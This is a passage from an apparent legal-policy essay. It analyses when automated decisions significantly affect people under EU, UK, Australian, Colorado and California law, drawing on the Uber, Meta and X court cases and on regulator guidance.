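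It does need to know whose account it is. Uber could use the same function, with the same stated reason of "suspected fraud", on a passenger. The passenger would be annoyed and have to find another taxi. The driver would lose her wages. A classifier that reads only the function's name and the reason would give both the same label, so it should also receive the type of account and, ideally, some measure of how much the person earns through it. (A penalty on a social media account raises the same problem when the user makes a living from their posts.)

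The amount of income at stake is a less reliable guide to seriousness. A driver who works only on Saturdays has less at stake than one who works every day, but may need that money to pay the rent. The deductions at Ola also show that a small sum can qualify if the platform takes it from money the driver has already earned. A sensible rule would therefore flag any loss of earnings the person is owed, whatever its size, and judge seriousness only for lost opportunities to earn.

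A platform could also get around a rule that flagged only blocked accounts by leaving a driver's account open and offering her almost no trips. The records would show no sanction, but her income would fall nearly as far as if she had been deactivated. To catch this, a classifier has to examine ride allocation, where the signal is much weaker.

### When small decisions add up

The appeal court found that ride assignment affects drivers significantly, even though missing one trip is hardly comparable to being refused a loan. A missed trip costs a driver perhaps €12, and another passenger may turn up two minutes later. The obvious explanation is that the effects add up, because the software assigns rides to the same driver thousands of times.

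Repeating a small decision does not necessarily make its overall effect serious, because gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a driver is one of two equally well-placed candidates for a trip 4,000 times a year. If the software picks between them at random, she can expect 2,000 trips, and in about two years out of three her total will be within 32 of that number. If the software instead gives a slight advantage to drivers with higher ratings, and her chance each time falls to 45%, she can expect 1,800 trips. At €12 a trip, that is a loss of €2,400 a year.

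This harm is visible only in the rule the software applies or in a long record of its results. The preference costs her an average of 60 cents per assignment, and she loses more than half of the trips to the other driver, which can also happen to a driver the software treats fairly. A classifier that labels one action at a time will label all 4,000 assignments ordinary, so it would need some kind of memory to account for accumulated harm.

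This is also a legal problem, because Article 22 refers to "a decision" in the singular. The appeal court could largely avoid it because the drivers had asked how the matching system worked. The judges therefore assessed the system and did not have to decide whether any particular trip was serious. The Court of Justice's later SCHUFA judgment concerned a single score, so it did not decide whether many small decisions can amount to a serious one.

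If a court counted every repeated decision as serious, it would struggle to decide where to stop. A streaming service makes thousands of choices about the same viewer, and over ten years these may well influence what she watches more than any single event in her life. The driver's case is stronger because the same company keeps affecting her livelihood and may keep pushing it in the same direction. It would be reasonable to require that one company repeatedly affect the same interest in the same direction, but no judgment in the Uber and Ola cases has set that test.

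Stichting WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a collective action against Uber in the Amsterdam district court. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the claim, alleges that Uber's automated ride assignment and its automated setting of pay for each ride both breach Article 22. The foundation wants Uber to stop both practices and compensate drivers. According to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026), Uber has categorically rejected the allegations.

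The foundation commissioned Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate the damage using data on actual trips, obtained through access requests. Oxera's preliminary findings were that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, and that 66.7% did in the British data, with an average loss of £5,337. For a Dutch driver who makes 4,000 trips a year, the average loss comes to less than €2 a trip.

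These are the claimants' figures, and the court has not yet tested them. The Dutch percentage alone would also fit a system that moved income between drivers without reducing the total, since slightly more than half of the drivers did not lose income. The British percentage is harder to explain this way. Such a redistribution would help Uber argue that it does not underpay drivers in general, but it would be less useful under Article 22, because a driver who loses €7,508 a year is seriously affected even if a colleague gains the same amount.

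The foundation wants to represent a group that includes everyone who has driven at least one trip for Uber in any of seven countries since 1 December 2020. For a driver who quit after a single trip, no effects have accumulated. To win for that driver, the foundation would have to argue that even one assignment or one fare meets the threshold, or that the system's potential to affect drivers seriously is enough. The second argument is closer to the appeal court's reasoning in 2023, and it would let an organisation label its matching system once, before launch, instead of waiting for each driver's losses to accumulate.

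Labelling the decisions "significant" would also have much larger consequences than it did in the information cases, where Uber had to explain its matching system. If Article 22 prohibits the system unless an exception applies, Uber has to find one. It could argue that assigning trips by software is necessary for its contracts with drivers, since no employee could study the file while a passenger waits. The foundation says that no exception is available. Having an employee approve each assignment would be absurd, but people could review the matching rules regularly and investigate when a driver's income drops. The 2023 rulings also did not have to decide whether that would count as human involvement in a decision the software still makes every few seconds.

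## Hidden accounts on X and Facebook: when a platform penalty becomes serious

Social media platforms can also penalize users with a shadowban, which makes their posts or account hard to find without telling them. Users can still log in, post and read what others write, so they may never notice, whereas a driver whose account Uber has blocked finds out as soon as she tries to work. *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that the term covers anything from complete suppression to reduced visibility in searches and recommendations.

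Two users have persuaded courts that a shadowban affected them significantly. Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, sued Meta, which owns Facebook, and Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate, sued X. In both cases, the judges relied partly on the user's occupation.

### A politician loses his audience

Meta removed several of Vandendriessche's posts, which it said broke its rules. They included pictures of the Saint Nicholas character Zwarte Piet in blackface, photographs of a Nazi book burning posted without comment, and a post that condemned a terrorist attack but reproduced the attacker's tweet. Meta also put a warning on his page. From February 2021 until the end of that year, it limited the page's organic reach, the number of people who see its unpaid posts.

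Meta told the appeal court in Ghent that a human reviewer had made the final decision on every sanction, but it produced evidence of this for only one. In its ruling of 3 June 2024, the court concluded that software had acted alone (Hof van beroep Gent, 2024).

It then found that removing the posts and adding warnings had no legal effect on Vandendriessche and did not affect him significantly. The shadowban did affect him significantly, because his reach had fallen considerably and Facebook is a very important medium for a politician who wants to spread a message. His posts reached an average of 54,376 people in January 2021 and 2,682 in March, a drop of more than 95%.

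The judges did not explain why they put the removals below the threshold. BDK Advokati suggests it was because Meta had removed only a handful of posts. That makes sense, since a removal eliminates the audience of one post, while the shadowban reduced the audience of everything he published for over ten months. But a classifier that works from the names of actions would probably rate the removals as more serious, because "delete post" sounds harsher than "reduce visibility".

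Small decisions can add up here, as in ride assignment. A platform that deleted nine out of ten of a politician's posts, one at a time, would shrink his total audience about as much as a shadowban, but the court did not have to decide whether that would be significant.

The judges also did not treat every real harm as significant. They found that the warnings did not meet the Article 22 threshold, but still awarded Vandendriessche €500 because two unjustified notices, including the warning on his page, had damaged his reputation. A classifier that flagged any harm a court might compensate would therefore flag cases that the judges placed below that threshold.

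The rest of his €27,279.03 in damages covered advertisements he bought to reach his own followers during the shadowban. Meta had hidden his unpaid posts but, from late May 2021, let him pay to promote them. The court thought this gave the impression that Meta only imposed penalties that cost it nothing, and weighed this heavily in finding that Meta had acted in bad faith.

### Why Meta lost even though it could automate

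Meta did win on the contract exception. The court accepted that Meta needed automated decisions to enforce its rules and keep Facebook and Instagram safe. It also found that Meta had acted on suspected rule-breaking and not on Vandendriessche's political opinions, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

The exception still requires safeguards. Vandendriessche could object to some of Meta's other penalties but had no way to contest the shadowban. Meta pointed to his objections to those other penalties and to letters from his lawyers, but the judges did not accept either as a substitute for a procedure in which someone competent could reconsider the shadowban and issue a new decision.

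The removals were also unlawful for a different reason. The Ghent Court of Appeal held that a privacy policy must disclose any automated decision-making, including decisions below the threshold, and Meta's mentioned only "automated processing". A year earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had read the right to information much more narrowly in the Uber and Ola cases. Under the Ghent reading, if a decision above the threshold went unrecognized, the user would lose the right to contest it, but the platform would still have to disclose that software makes such decisions.

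Vandendriessche also claimed that the shadowban had continued after 2021. His average reach was 89,345 people per post in 2020, 4,614 from March to December 2021, and 24,284 in 2022. Meta blamed the remaining gap partly on a change in early 2021 that showed all users less political and social content. The judges found this explanation possible and the longer shadowban unproven, noting that he could have compared his figures with those of other politicians in his party. So a fall in reach helps show how much someone lost, but it doesn't show that the platform made a decision about that person.

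### Five days out of the search results

On 11 October 2023, Mekić, who had more than 20,000 followers on X, posted about an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse. He quoted a warning that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would be scanned to find a relatively small number of criminals, and linked to a Dutch news article with the word *kinderporno* ("child porn") in its headline. X's software, which looked for particular words, flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation and hid his account and posts from searches. X did not tell him about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users. X lifted it on 16 October after a review found it was a mistake, but did not notify him.

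Mekić asked X for his data and an explanation of any automated decisions, and went to court when X replied with links to its privacy policy. X argued that the restriction was not solely automated because people had set the software's parameters. The Amsterdam district court rejected this argument in an order of 4 July (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). People design every such system, so the judges asked whether anyone had been involved in the decision to restrict this account.

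They gave two reasons for finding a significant effect. The first was that Mekić used the account to promote himself professionally, so being harder to find affected his employment. The second was that the flag could lead X to link him to child abuse and report him to NCMEC, an American organisation that combats the exploitation of children. He might then face a criminal complaint and be refused entry to the United States.

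The second reason is more surprising, because the judges counted a consequence that nobody had shown to have occurred. X denied that it reported such cases automatically or had reported Mekić, and later in the same order the judges found too little evidence to assume that it had. The Article 29 Working Party's criteria, which the court quoted, allow this, since they refer to a decision's "potential" to affect someone. But a chain of unlikely events can lead from almost any moderation decision to something terrible, so a classifier would need to estimate how likely each step is. It would also need the reason for the restriction, because hiding the same account for suspected spam would carry no risk of a child-abuse report.

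The court did not discuss that the restriction lasted only five days. Its summary of the criteria lists a prolonged or permanent effect as only one of several alternatives. In March 2021 the same court had found that a temporary block on Uber drivers was not significant because it had no lasting consequences. The risk of a criminal complaint might explain the difference, since a complaint can outlast the restriction that led to it. The professional reason is harder to reconcile with the earlier ruling, because the judges did not identify any client or assignment that Mekić lost in those five days. The order therefore only weakly supports a rule that every short restriction on a professional's account is serious.

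The finding that the effect was significant also placed a fairly small burden on X. The judges agreed that X had a responsibility to protect its platform and did not blame it for restricting the account while it investigated. X's mistake was failing to explain the decision, and the court ordered it to provide an explanation or pay €4,000 a day.

### What the appeal court decided

X offered Mekić some of the information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. The district court then upheld the daily penalty. Universiteit Leiden (2025) reported that X feared setting a precedent.

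On 14 April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also ruled largely against X. By then the dispute was about "Guano", X's internal record of the actions taken on an account, which X had released with large parts blacked out. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full record and checked X's claims of trade secrecy section by section. X could not explain, for example, why showing this user the labels on his own content would help anyone get around its systems. The court let X withhold employees' names, and also the exact times of automated actions, because bots could exploit knowledge of how fast its systems respond.

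ICTRecht reports no finding by the appeal court on how seriously the restriction affected Mekić, on his profession, or on the five days. Its account is therefore no reason to read the appeal ruling as endorsing the district court's view on those points.

### The same button, different users

The evidence of harm differed greatly between the two cases. Vandendriessche could show that he had lost about 95% of his reach, and his restriction lasted most of a year. Mekić was restricted for five days and faced a risk that apparently never materialised. Both men, however, needed to be visible for their work. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) likewise attributes the Ghent result to Vandendriessche's position as a politician together with his lost reach.

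Neither court had to consider a user who posts holiday photographs for 40 friends. A month of reduced visibility would probably be trivial for her, unless the platform suspected her of something like child abuse. It could leave a wedding photographer who gets most of his bookings through Instagram without work for the summer. The function call would look the same in both cases, as it would for blocking an Uber driver or a passenger, so a classifier needs to know something about the user.

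Follower counts would help a little. They would flag Vandendriessche, who had about 217,000 followers in 2020, but also an anonymous account that reposts jokes to half a million people. They would miss a translator who finds all her clients among 300 followers. Better signals might be a business account, a link to a booking page, or a history of paid advertising.

Platforms may know more than they admit about how seriously a penalty affects a particular user. X wrote to Mekić that its child-exploitation filter had safeguards meant to avoid restricting journalists and researchers. In court, X described him as a journalist doing a PhD on automated decision-making, so the safeguards seem to have failed for the kind of user they were supposed to protect. Vandendriessche alleged that Meta's internal systems labelled him a "Confirmed Civic Actor", someone who often posts political content.

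That label would be very useful to a stakes classifier, but Vandendriessche complained that it breached the GDPR. The court did not rule on this because he had asked for no remedy. The problem is real, though, because a platform has to profile its users to recognise who would suffer most from a penalty, and a politician's profile may reveal political opinions. Asking users to declare that they depend on their account for work would be less intrusive, but spammers could easily make the same declaration.

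### Does moderation at scale make this impossible?

Platforms can reasonably object that they restrict far too many accounts to investigate each owner's career first. A delay could also do harm if the flagged post is child abuse material. The Ghent court accepted much of this when it allowed Meta to automate, but it required a way for the user to contest the result afterwards.

Reviewing only the cases where users object could cost far less than reviewing every case in advance. Suppose a platform restricts a million accounts a month and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every case would take about 1,040 full-time employees. If 2% of users object, reviewing only their cases would take about 21. The users who object are also likely to include many of those with the most to lose, and they can explain what the account is for, so the platform needs to do less profiling.

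This only works if users know about the restriction. With a shadowban they usually don't, which makes secrecy a bigger problem than automation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses this by requiring platforms to give reasons for restricting visibility, whoever the user is, with narrow exceptions. Mekić also sued under that law. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, recounts that X called the duty disproportionate, but the district court found no general exception on that ground. The court awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for as compensation for the paid service he missed.

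A platform could adopt the same approach under Article 22 and treat every restriction on a whole account as significant. The holiday photographer would get a notice and an appeal she may not need, but the platform would no longer have to guess who is a politician. The false alarms would create fairly little work if most of those users never objected, but much more if the label also triggered a human review before every restriction. The UK's data protection regulator has its own rule for groups that mix people who are significantly affected with people who are not.

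Notices can also help people evade moderation. Meta argued that if it explained how many "strikes" lead to which penalty, users could plan their harmful behaviour around the limits. The Ghent Court of Appeal was not convinced and said Meta should disclose what earns a strike, how many lead to each penalty, and how long the penalty lasts. Leerssen accepts that explanations could help spammers and that giving them at scale can be expensive, but considers these concerns mostly theoretical while platforms explain so little. Some secrecy is easy to defend when a spammer who learns that an account is hidden can simply open another, but much harder when the account belongs to a politician who has spent years building a page under a known name and can't start again under a new one.

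## The British and Australian tests: an open standard with examples

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 of the British version, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Australia has never had an equivalent of Article 22, but from 10 December 2026 organisations there must explain in their privacy policies which kinds of serious decisions they make with the help of software. Both countries describe in general terms how serious an effect has to be and rely on a regulator for examples, whereas some US states list the domains their rules cover.

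The British threshold is close to the old one. A "significant decision" is one that produces a legal effect for a person or "has a similarly significant effect". The rules for decisions that meet this threshold have changed much more. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, on the move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it informs the person and lets them respond, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

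Failing to recognize a significant decision therefore usually breaks a different rule in Britain than in the EU. If a bank lets software freeze an account and wrongly labels the decision "ordinary", an EU bank may have had no right to automate it. A British bank probably did, but has failed to tell the customer how to challenge the decision.

### For the police, only adverse effects count

A parallel rule covers the police and other authorities when they use personal data for law enforcement. Under section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended, a decision is significant only if it has an "adverse legal effect" or a "similarly significant adverse effect". The general rule is not limited to adverse effects, and the ICO's examples of legal effects include both approving and refusing a benefit.

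Suppose police software decided how often suspects on bail must report to a station. Ending the requirement for one suspect would not be a significant decision, but making another report every day probably would be. A classifier would have to wait for the outcome before labelling the decision, then act before the outcome took effect. Waiting for the outcome would save work if most outcomes were favourable.

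But whether a decision is "adverse" depends on what it is compared with. A suspect who has to report weekly instead of daily is better off than before, but worse off than someone with no conditions. A decision can also help one person and harm another. If software closes an investigation, for example, that helps the suspect but disappoints whoever reported the crime. The Act defines significance "in relation to a data subject", so a classifier should check the effect on each person the decision concerns. It also can't rely on words like "approved", because an office might approve a benefit of £90 a week for someone entitled to £120, leaving them £30 a week short. The general rule avoids this problem by counting approvals too.

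The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then properly reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant adverse effect. For those types, a classifier could look up the answer instead of estimating how serious the effect is.

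### The ICO's three questions

The ICO published draft guidance on the general rule on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December, and the ICO is keeping the previous guidance available until one does (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon expected later in the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026). The details below could still change.

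An organisation has to ask three questions about its system:

1. Is it making a decision about a person?
2. Is that decision significant?
3. Is it solely automated, meaning that there is no meaningful human involvement?

If the answer to every question is yes, the safeguards apply. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) advises considering the questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point. For example, if software rejects 900 of 1,000 job applicants before a manager personally decides who gets an offer, the decision for those 900 is the rejection, which nobody reviewed. An employer that thinks of the job offer as the decision may miss this, because a manager did make the offer.

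#### Applying a rule or evaluating a person

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) describes a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. To make a decision, a system has to evaluate personal information in some way. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept, and its software rejects the others, the business made the decision and the software only applied it. A lettings platform does make a decision when it uses someone's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to judge whether they may rent an expensive property.

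Many systems fall between these examples. Suppose a clocking-in system automatically dismisses anyone who is late five times. A person set the rule and the software only counts, so the employer could argue that the system decides nothing, even though someone loses their job. In a milder ICO example, an HR manager reviews the clocking-in data before issuing a warning. The ICO classes this as a decision with meaningful human involvement, which suggests that the manager's review keeps the warning outside the rules on automated decisions. The ICO also counts working out someone's tax bill as a legal effect, and this is largely a matter of applying rules.

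The draft is hard to reconcile on this point because it also does not count the people who design a system as human involvement. The Amsterdam district court took the same view when X argued that people had set its filter's parameters. A manager who writes "refuse anyone with a score below 600" could be the human decision-maker under the first question, or only a designer under the third.

A lender could exploit this by approximating its credit model with 300 if-then rules, having a manager sign them, and claiming that the manager had decided every case in advance. A classifier would be harder to evade if it checked which facts about the person a rule uses instead of who wrote the rule. The payment card rule uses only the type of card, while the dismissal rule uses the employee's record. This test is stricter than the ICO's wording, but it would catch both the 300 rules and the automatic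 dismissal.

#### Nine areas to consider

For the second question, the ICO looks for an impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices equivalent to a legal effect. An organisation that is unsure should consider how far the decision affects the person's:

- financial circumstances, including access to a bank account;
- employment;
- health;
- education;
- housing;
- access to essential services, public or private;
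- reputation;
- behaviour;
- choices.

A language model could often recognise the first seven from the text of a request. Behaviour and choices are much broader, since every advertisement is meant to affect at least one of them. The ICO writes only that a decision affecting any of these areas "may" be significant, so the list can help a classifier find candidates but not determine which of them are significant. The law firm Slaughter and May thinks the new examples could bring more decisions and market sectors within the rules, citing dynamic pricing and recommendations that nudge teenagers towards unhealthy eating.

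In one of the ICO's examples, software freezes a bank account over possible fraud. The ICO says this "can be" a significant decision because it affects the customer's finances and may have knock-on effects. The example sets no minimum duration or balance, so a rule based on it would be easy to program, but it is unclear whether a ten-minute freeze on an empty account would count.

The ICO also considers a film recommendation a solely automated decision, so it falls outside the rules only because its effect is typically too small. In another example, a children's game uses similar technology to profile children as they play and offer them personalised advantages to keep them playing, for instance by making them feel they will miss out if they stop. The ICO considers this likely to be significant because it manipulates the children's behaviour.

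A classifier might be given only the game's pending action, such as "give player 8841 fifty coins", which sounds more harmless than recommending a violent film. It would also need the information that the player is a child and that the company designed the offer to prolong play. That information is more likely to be in a design document than in the action, so the company should assess the system before launch.

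On the third question, the ICO, like the Working Party, wants a competent reviewer who can change the result. The reviewer must also check every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If a bank reviews an automated credit limit only when the customer complains, the original decision was still solely automated.

### When an organisation cannot tell who is affected

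A bank that freezes accounts may not know which customers were about to pay rent. The ICO's draft addresses this problem by telling organisations to apply the safeguards to all their decisions unless they are "confident" that they can accurately identify who will be significantly affected.

This in effect sets a default for when a classifier is unreliable. If the classifier sorts people well, the organisation can follow its labels. Otherwise it should treat the whole group as significantly affected. This avoids missed cases within the group but makes every ordinary decision a false alarm.

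Suppose a bank's software freezes 20,000 accounts a year, 4,000 of them with serious effects, and a classifier is right 90% of the time for both serious and ordinary freezes. It labels 14,800 freezes ordinary, including 400 serious ones. If the safeguards cost an average of £4 per customer, extending them to all 14,800 costs £59,200, or £148 for each serious case the classifier missed. That seems a reasonable price for telling someone why they can't reach their rent money and how to regain access to it.

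Now suppose only 20 of the 20,000 freezes are serious. The same classifier would miss two of them, and protecting everyone it labelled ordinary would cost about £36,000 for each of those two customers. More generally, let *q* be the share of serious cases among the decisions labelled ordinary, *h* the harm that the safeguards would prevent in one serious case, and *c* their cost per person. Protecting everyone labelled ordinary is worth the cost if *q* × *h* is greater than *c*. The classifier's accuracy alone can't determine this, because *q* also depends on how common serious effects are.

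The ICO's default doesn't specify how common seriously affected people must be. Taken literally, it could cover film recommendations, since millions of viewers probably include someone with a gambling problem for whom a film about poker is a bad idea. The ICO avoids this result by judging recommendations by their typical effect. An organisation could sensibly apply the draft by first asking whether a type of decision seriously affects more than a handful of people, with the exact number left to judgement, and then protecting everyone if it can't tell who those people are.

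An organisation also has to justify its confidence. To learn that its classifier is right 90% of the time, the bank would have to find out what happened to a sample of customers, including some whose freezes the classifier labelled ordinary. It could start by asking 500 of them whether they missed a payment. A bank that has never checked has little basis for confidence and should use the default. The Bayreuth court took a similar approach to credit scores, putting the burden on the company with better access to the evidence. But in practice the organisation judges itself, as the recruiters in a separate ICO study did.

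#### What the default costs

The default requires safeguards for everyone, but it doesn't require a human to review every decision in advance. Most of the work is therefore in explaining decisions and handling objections. A standard paragraph would make explaining almost no work, but Slaughter and May quote the draft as requiring "decision-specific information about the actual outcome". Software can produce much of this if the organisation recorded the reasons for each decision. Objections from people who lost very little may still delay the review of someone who cannot buy food.

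The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates that reading the guidance will cost each organisation £111, or roughly £4.9 million in total for the estimated 44,000 British businesses using automated decision-making. It also expects continuing costs for record keeping and handling requests, but attributes these mainly to the legislation and gives no amount per organisation. The £4 in the example above is therefore only an illustration, and the real figure could be far higher for a company whose software cannot explain its results.

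The default also doesn't solve the problem of sensitive data. If the bank's fraud model used health data, each significant decision would need either explicit consent or a public-interest condition together with a contract or law. A notice sent afterwards would not meet that requirement. If the bank couldn't identify which customers were seriously affected, it would in practice have to meet the stricter requirement for every customer or stop using the data.

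### Australia's duty to disclose

Australia's new duty is much lighter. The *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024* added it to the first of the Australian Privacy Principles, which bind federal government agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and some others. *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*, guidelines from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, sets out when the duty applies. The organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it; the decision "could reasonably be expected" to significantly affect a person's rights or interests; and the program must use that person's information.

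If so, the organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of information involved, the kinds of decisions software makes alone, and the kinds it helps people make. OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) explains that the duty covers decisions made from 10 December 2026, even if the organisation set up the program earlier.

The phrase "could reasonably be expected" refers to what an organisation should foresee, so the organisation can label a type of decision in advance. Like the general British rule, the test counts benefits as well as harms. "Interests" are broader than legal rights. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation document from May, draws on Australian administrative law, where interests can include someone's livelihood, reputation or home.

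The OAIC illustrates the threshold with Glowride, a fictional ride-hailing company whose software can suspend customers' accounts. A suspension would only mildly inconvenience most customers, but it could significantly affect someone who depends on Glowride to reach medical appointments or keep a job. A passenger on dialysis could have more to lose than a driver who works one evening a month, although the Uber cases might suggest that blocking a passenger is trivial compared with blocking a driver.

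Glowride faces the same uncertainty as the British bank but can handle it more easily. It can disclose in its privacy policy that software suspends accounts, without finding out which customers rely on the service. The Australian duty gives people no right to contest the decision or receive an individual notice, so an unnecessary disclosure adds little more than a sentence to the policy. The passenger on dialysis also gets much less help, because the disclosure does not get them to hospital.

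### How far the duty reaches software that assists a person

Australian privacy policies must also describe decisions that software helps people make, so the Australian duty covers systems that the British rule leaves out when a person is meaningfully involved. The ICO's impact assessment notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" rather than automated decision-making. In Australia, that label doesn't settle whether the duty applies. If an Australian organisation wrongly treats a human review as meaningful, the only result may be that it lists a decision as assisted when software makes it alone. In Britain, the same mistake can remove the safeguards altogether.

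The software must still contribute enough to the decision. According to the explanatory memorandum to the Australian bill, "substantially" means that the program is a key factor in facilitating the human's decision, and "directly" means that it has a direct connection with the decision. In the OAIC's Excel examples, a formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline is covered if the score is a key factor in choosing whom to help first, but a formula that only calculates a person's age from their date of birth is not.

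It is harder than it looks to explain why the age formula falls outside the duty. If a pension starts at 67, changing the calculated age from 67 to 66 changes the outcome completely, while changing a caller's score may move them only one place in the queue. The formula's exclusion therefore can't be explained by saying that the result never depends on it. A better explanation is that the formula involves no judgement about the person. This resembles the ICO's distinction between applying a rule and evaluating someone, although the Australian definition of a computer program expressly includes simple rule-based processes. A program that then refused the pension because the person was 66 would be making a decision, even though the rule was simple.

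The issues paper gives a borderline example of a fictional aged-care agency that uses a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend whether they are eligible for support. Staff always make the final decision. The OAIC asked the public whether this use was covered, but did not answer the question. After the consultation, it published *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) on 30 September, which refers to programs that "make or inform decisions".

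HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* reports that, under the OAIC's September guidance, human approval does not automatically exempt software from the duty. The factors include how much the person relies on the output, whether they can override it, and how closely the program is built into the process. The duty therefore seems likely to cover the chatbot's recommendations if staff usually follow them. Whether it covers the chatbot's summaries is less certain. Summarising a document does not generally trigger the duty, but it can if the summary substantially informs a serious decision. If the chatbot leaves out an applicant's three recent falls, even a conscientious employee could refuse support without knowing anything was missing.

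An employer can also fall under the duty without buying a decision-making system. The issues paper suggests that a company may have "arranged for" a program if it merely lets staff use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments that determine promotions. A developer that hosts software for others but does not use it may be outside the duty. Under the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, the company that produces a score can be the decision-maker.

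Australia's test also covers refusing or failing to do something. In another of the OAIC's fictional cases, a job site promotes an engineering vacancy mainly to men, and a female graduate never sees it. The OAIC asked whether this was a "decision" about her. If so, a classifier that runs only when software takes an action would miss it, because the site did nothing to her directly. To catch it, the classifier would have to compare the people who saw the advert with similar people who did not.

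Outsiders will have trouble checking whether organisations disclose everything they should. In October 2025 the OAIC reviewed 23 government agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions and already had to publish information about how they operate. Its percentages correspond to four agencies that disclosed automated decision-making and two that were probably using it without saying so. For the other 17, neither their published information nor external sources showed whether they used it.

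## Colorado and California: lists of covered decisions

Legislators can avoid some of the guesswork about who will suffer by listing the areas of life in which a decision counts as serious. A company then checks whether its decision concerns, say, a home or a loan, instead of estimating how badly it will affect somebody. Colorado and California have both chosen this approach, and in both states the duties start on 1 January 2027. (The EU's AI Act also has a list, which it uses to classify whole systems.)

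Colorado's list is in the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026. It replaced SB 24-205, a 2024 act that never took effect. California's list is in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). Colorado calls covered decisions "consequential" and California calls them "significant", but both definitions combine a domain, a type of outcome, and a role for the technology.

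| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Domains on both lists | Education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, health care | The same five |
| Domains on one list only | Insurance; essential government services and public benefits | Independent contracting, alongside employment |
| Outcome | Provision, access, eligibility, selection or compensation, and some differences in price or terms | "Provision or denial" |
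| Technology's role | Its output "materially influences" the decision | It replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making |
| Main exclusions | Advertising, product recommendations, search, content moderation, fraud prevention, tools that only summarise or organise | Advertising; housing decisions based solely on vacancy or receipt of payment |

Colorado and California sometimes use the same name for domains that cover different things. Colorado's employment domain includes only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it excludes a self-employed Uber driver. In California, automatically deactivating that driver's account would probably count as a suspension or termination. California's definition of housing covers any "sleeping place", even for temporary occupancy. If a large hotel chain's software refused someone a room for one night because of a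 risk score, that would seem to qualify. A charity's homeless shelter could probably use the same software without these restrictions, because many nonprofits do not count as businesses under California's privacy law.

The difference in outcomes matters most early in a decision. If a lender's software tells a woman that she isn't eligible to apply for a mortgage, Colorado's text clearly covers that decision. In California, she would have to argue that the lender had denied her a loan even though she never got to apply for one.

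California's rules don't apply if a human is properly involved in the decision. As under the EU guidelines, the reviewer must understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's definition includes software that only guides or assists a decision. To "materially influence" a decision, the output must be more than a negligible ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This is a much lower threshold than the "draws strongly" test for German credit scores. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) notes that the definition of "materially influence" does not address the human's role. Colorado mostly uses human review as a remedy, which someone who gets an adverse outcome can request "to the extent commercially reasonable".

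Some of Colorado's exclusions leave out decisions that courts and regulators elsewhere have taken seriously. The content moderation exclusion would cover the shadowbans on Facebook and X. The fraud prevention exclusion probably covers a bank's automatic freeze on a suspicious account, though a customer could argue that it covers only controls the law requires. California has no such exclusion and lists deposit accounts as a financial service, but it is unclear whether a temporary freeze "denies" that service.

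### A résumé ranking that a recruiter reads

Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants. A recruiter opens the first 50 résumés and invites ten people to an interview.

Both lists include hiring, and a rejection counts as an outcome under both, so the only open question is the software's role. Under California's rules, the recruiter probably made the decision herself for the 40 applicants she rejected after reading their résumés, provided she understood the ranking and could depart from it. Nobody read the other 450 résumés, so those applicants were in effect rejected by the ranking alone, and the rules should apply to them. If she had read all 500 properly, the rules would not apply to anyone.

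The employer has to notify the 450 applicants about the software and explain its use on request. But it does not have to let them opt out if it uses the software only to assess their ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

In Colorado, the ranking clearly influenced the 450 rejections, since it determined whose résumés the recruiter opened. The harder case is the diligent recruiter who reads all 500 with the ranking beside her. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two definitions of a negligible factor:

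- **Standard 1:** the factor has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact. It does not become negligible just because other factors mattered more.
- **Standard 2:** the factor is not a "substantial" one. It may be negligible if independent information played a "significantly larger role".

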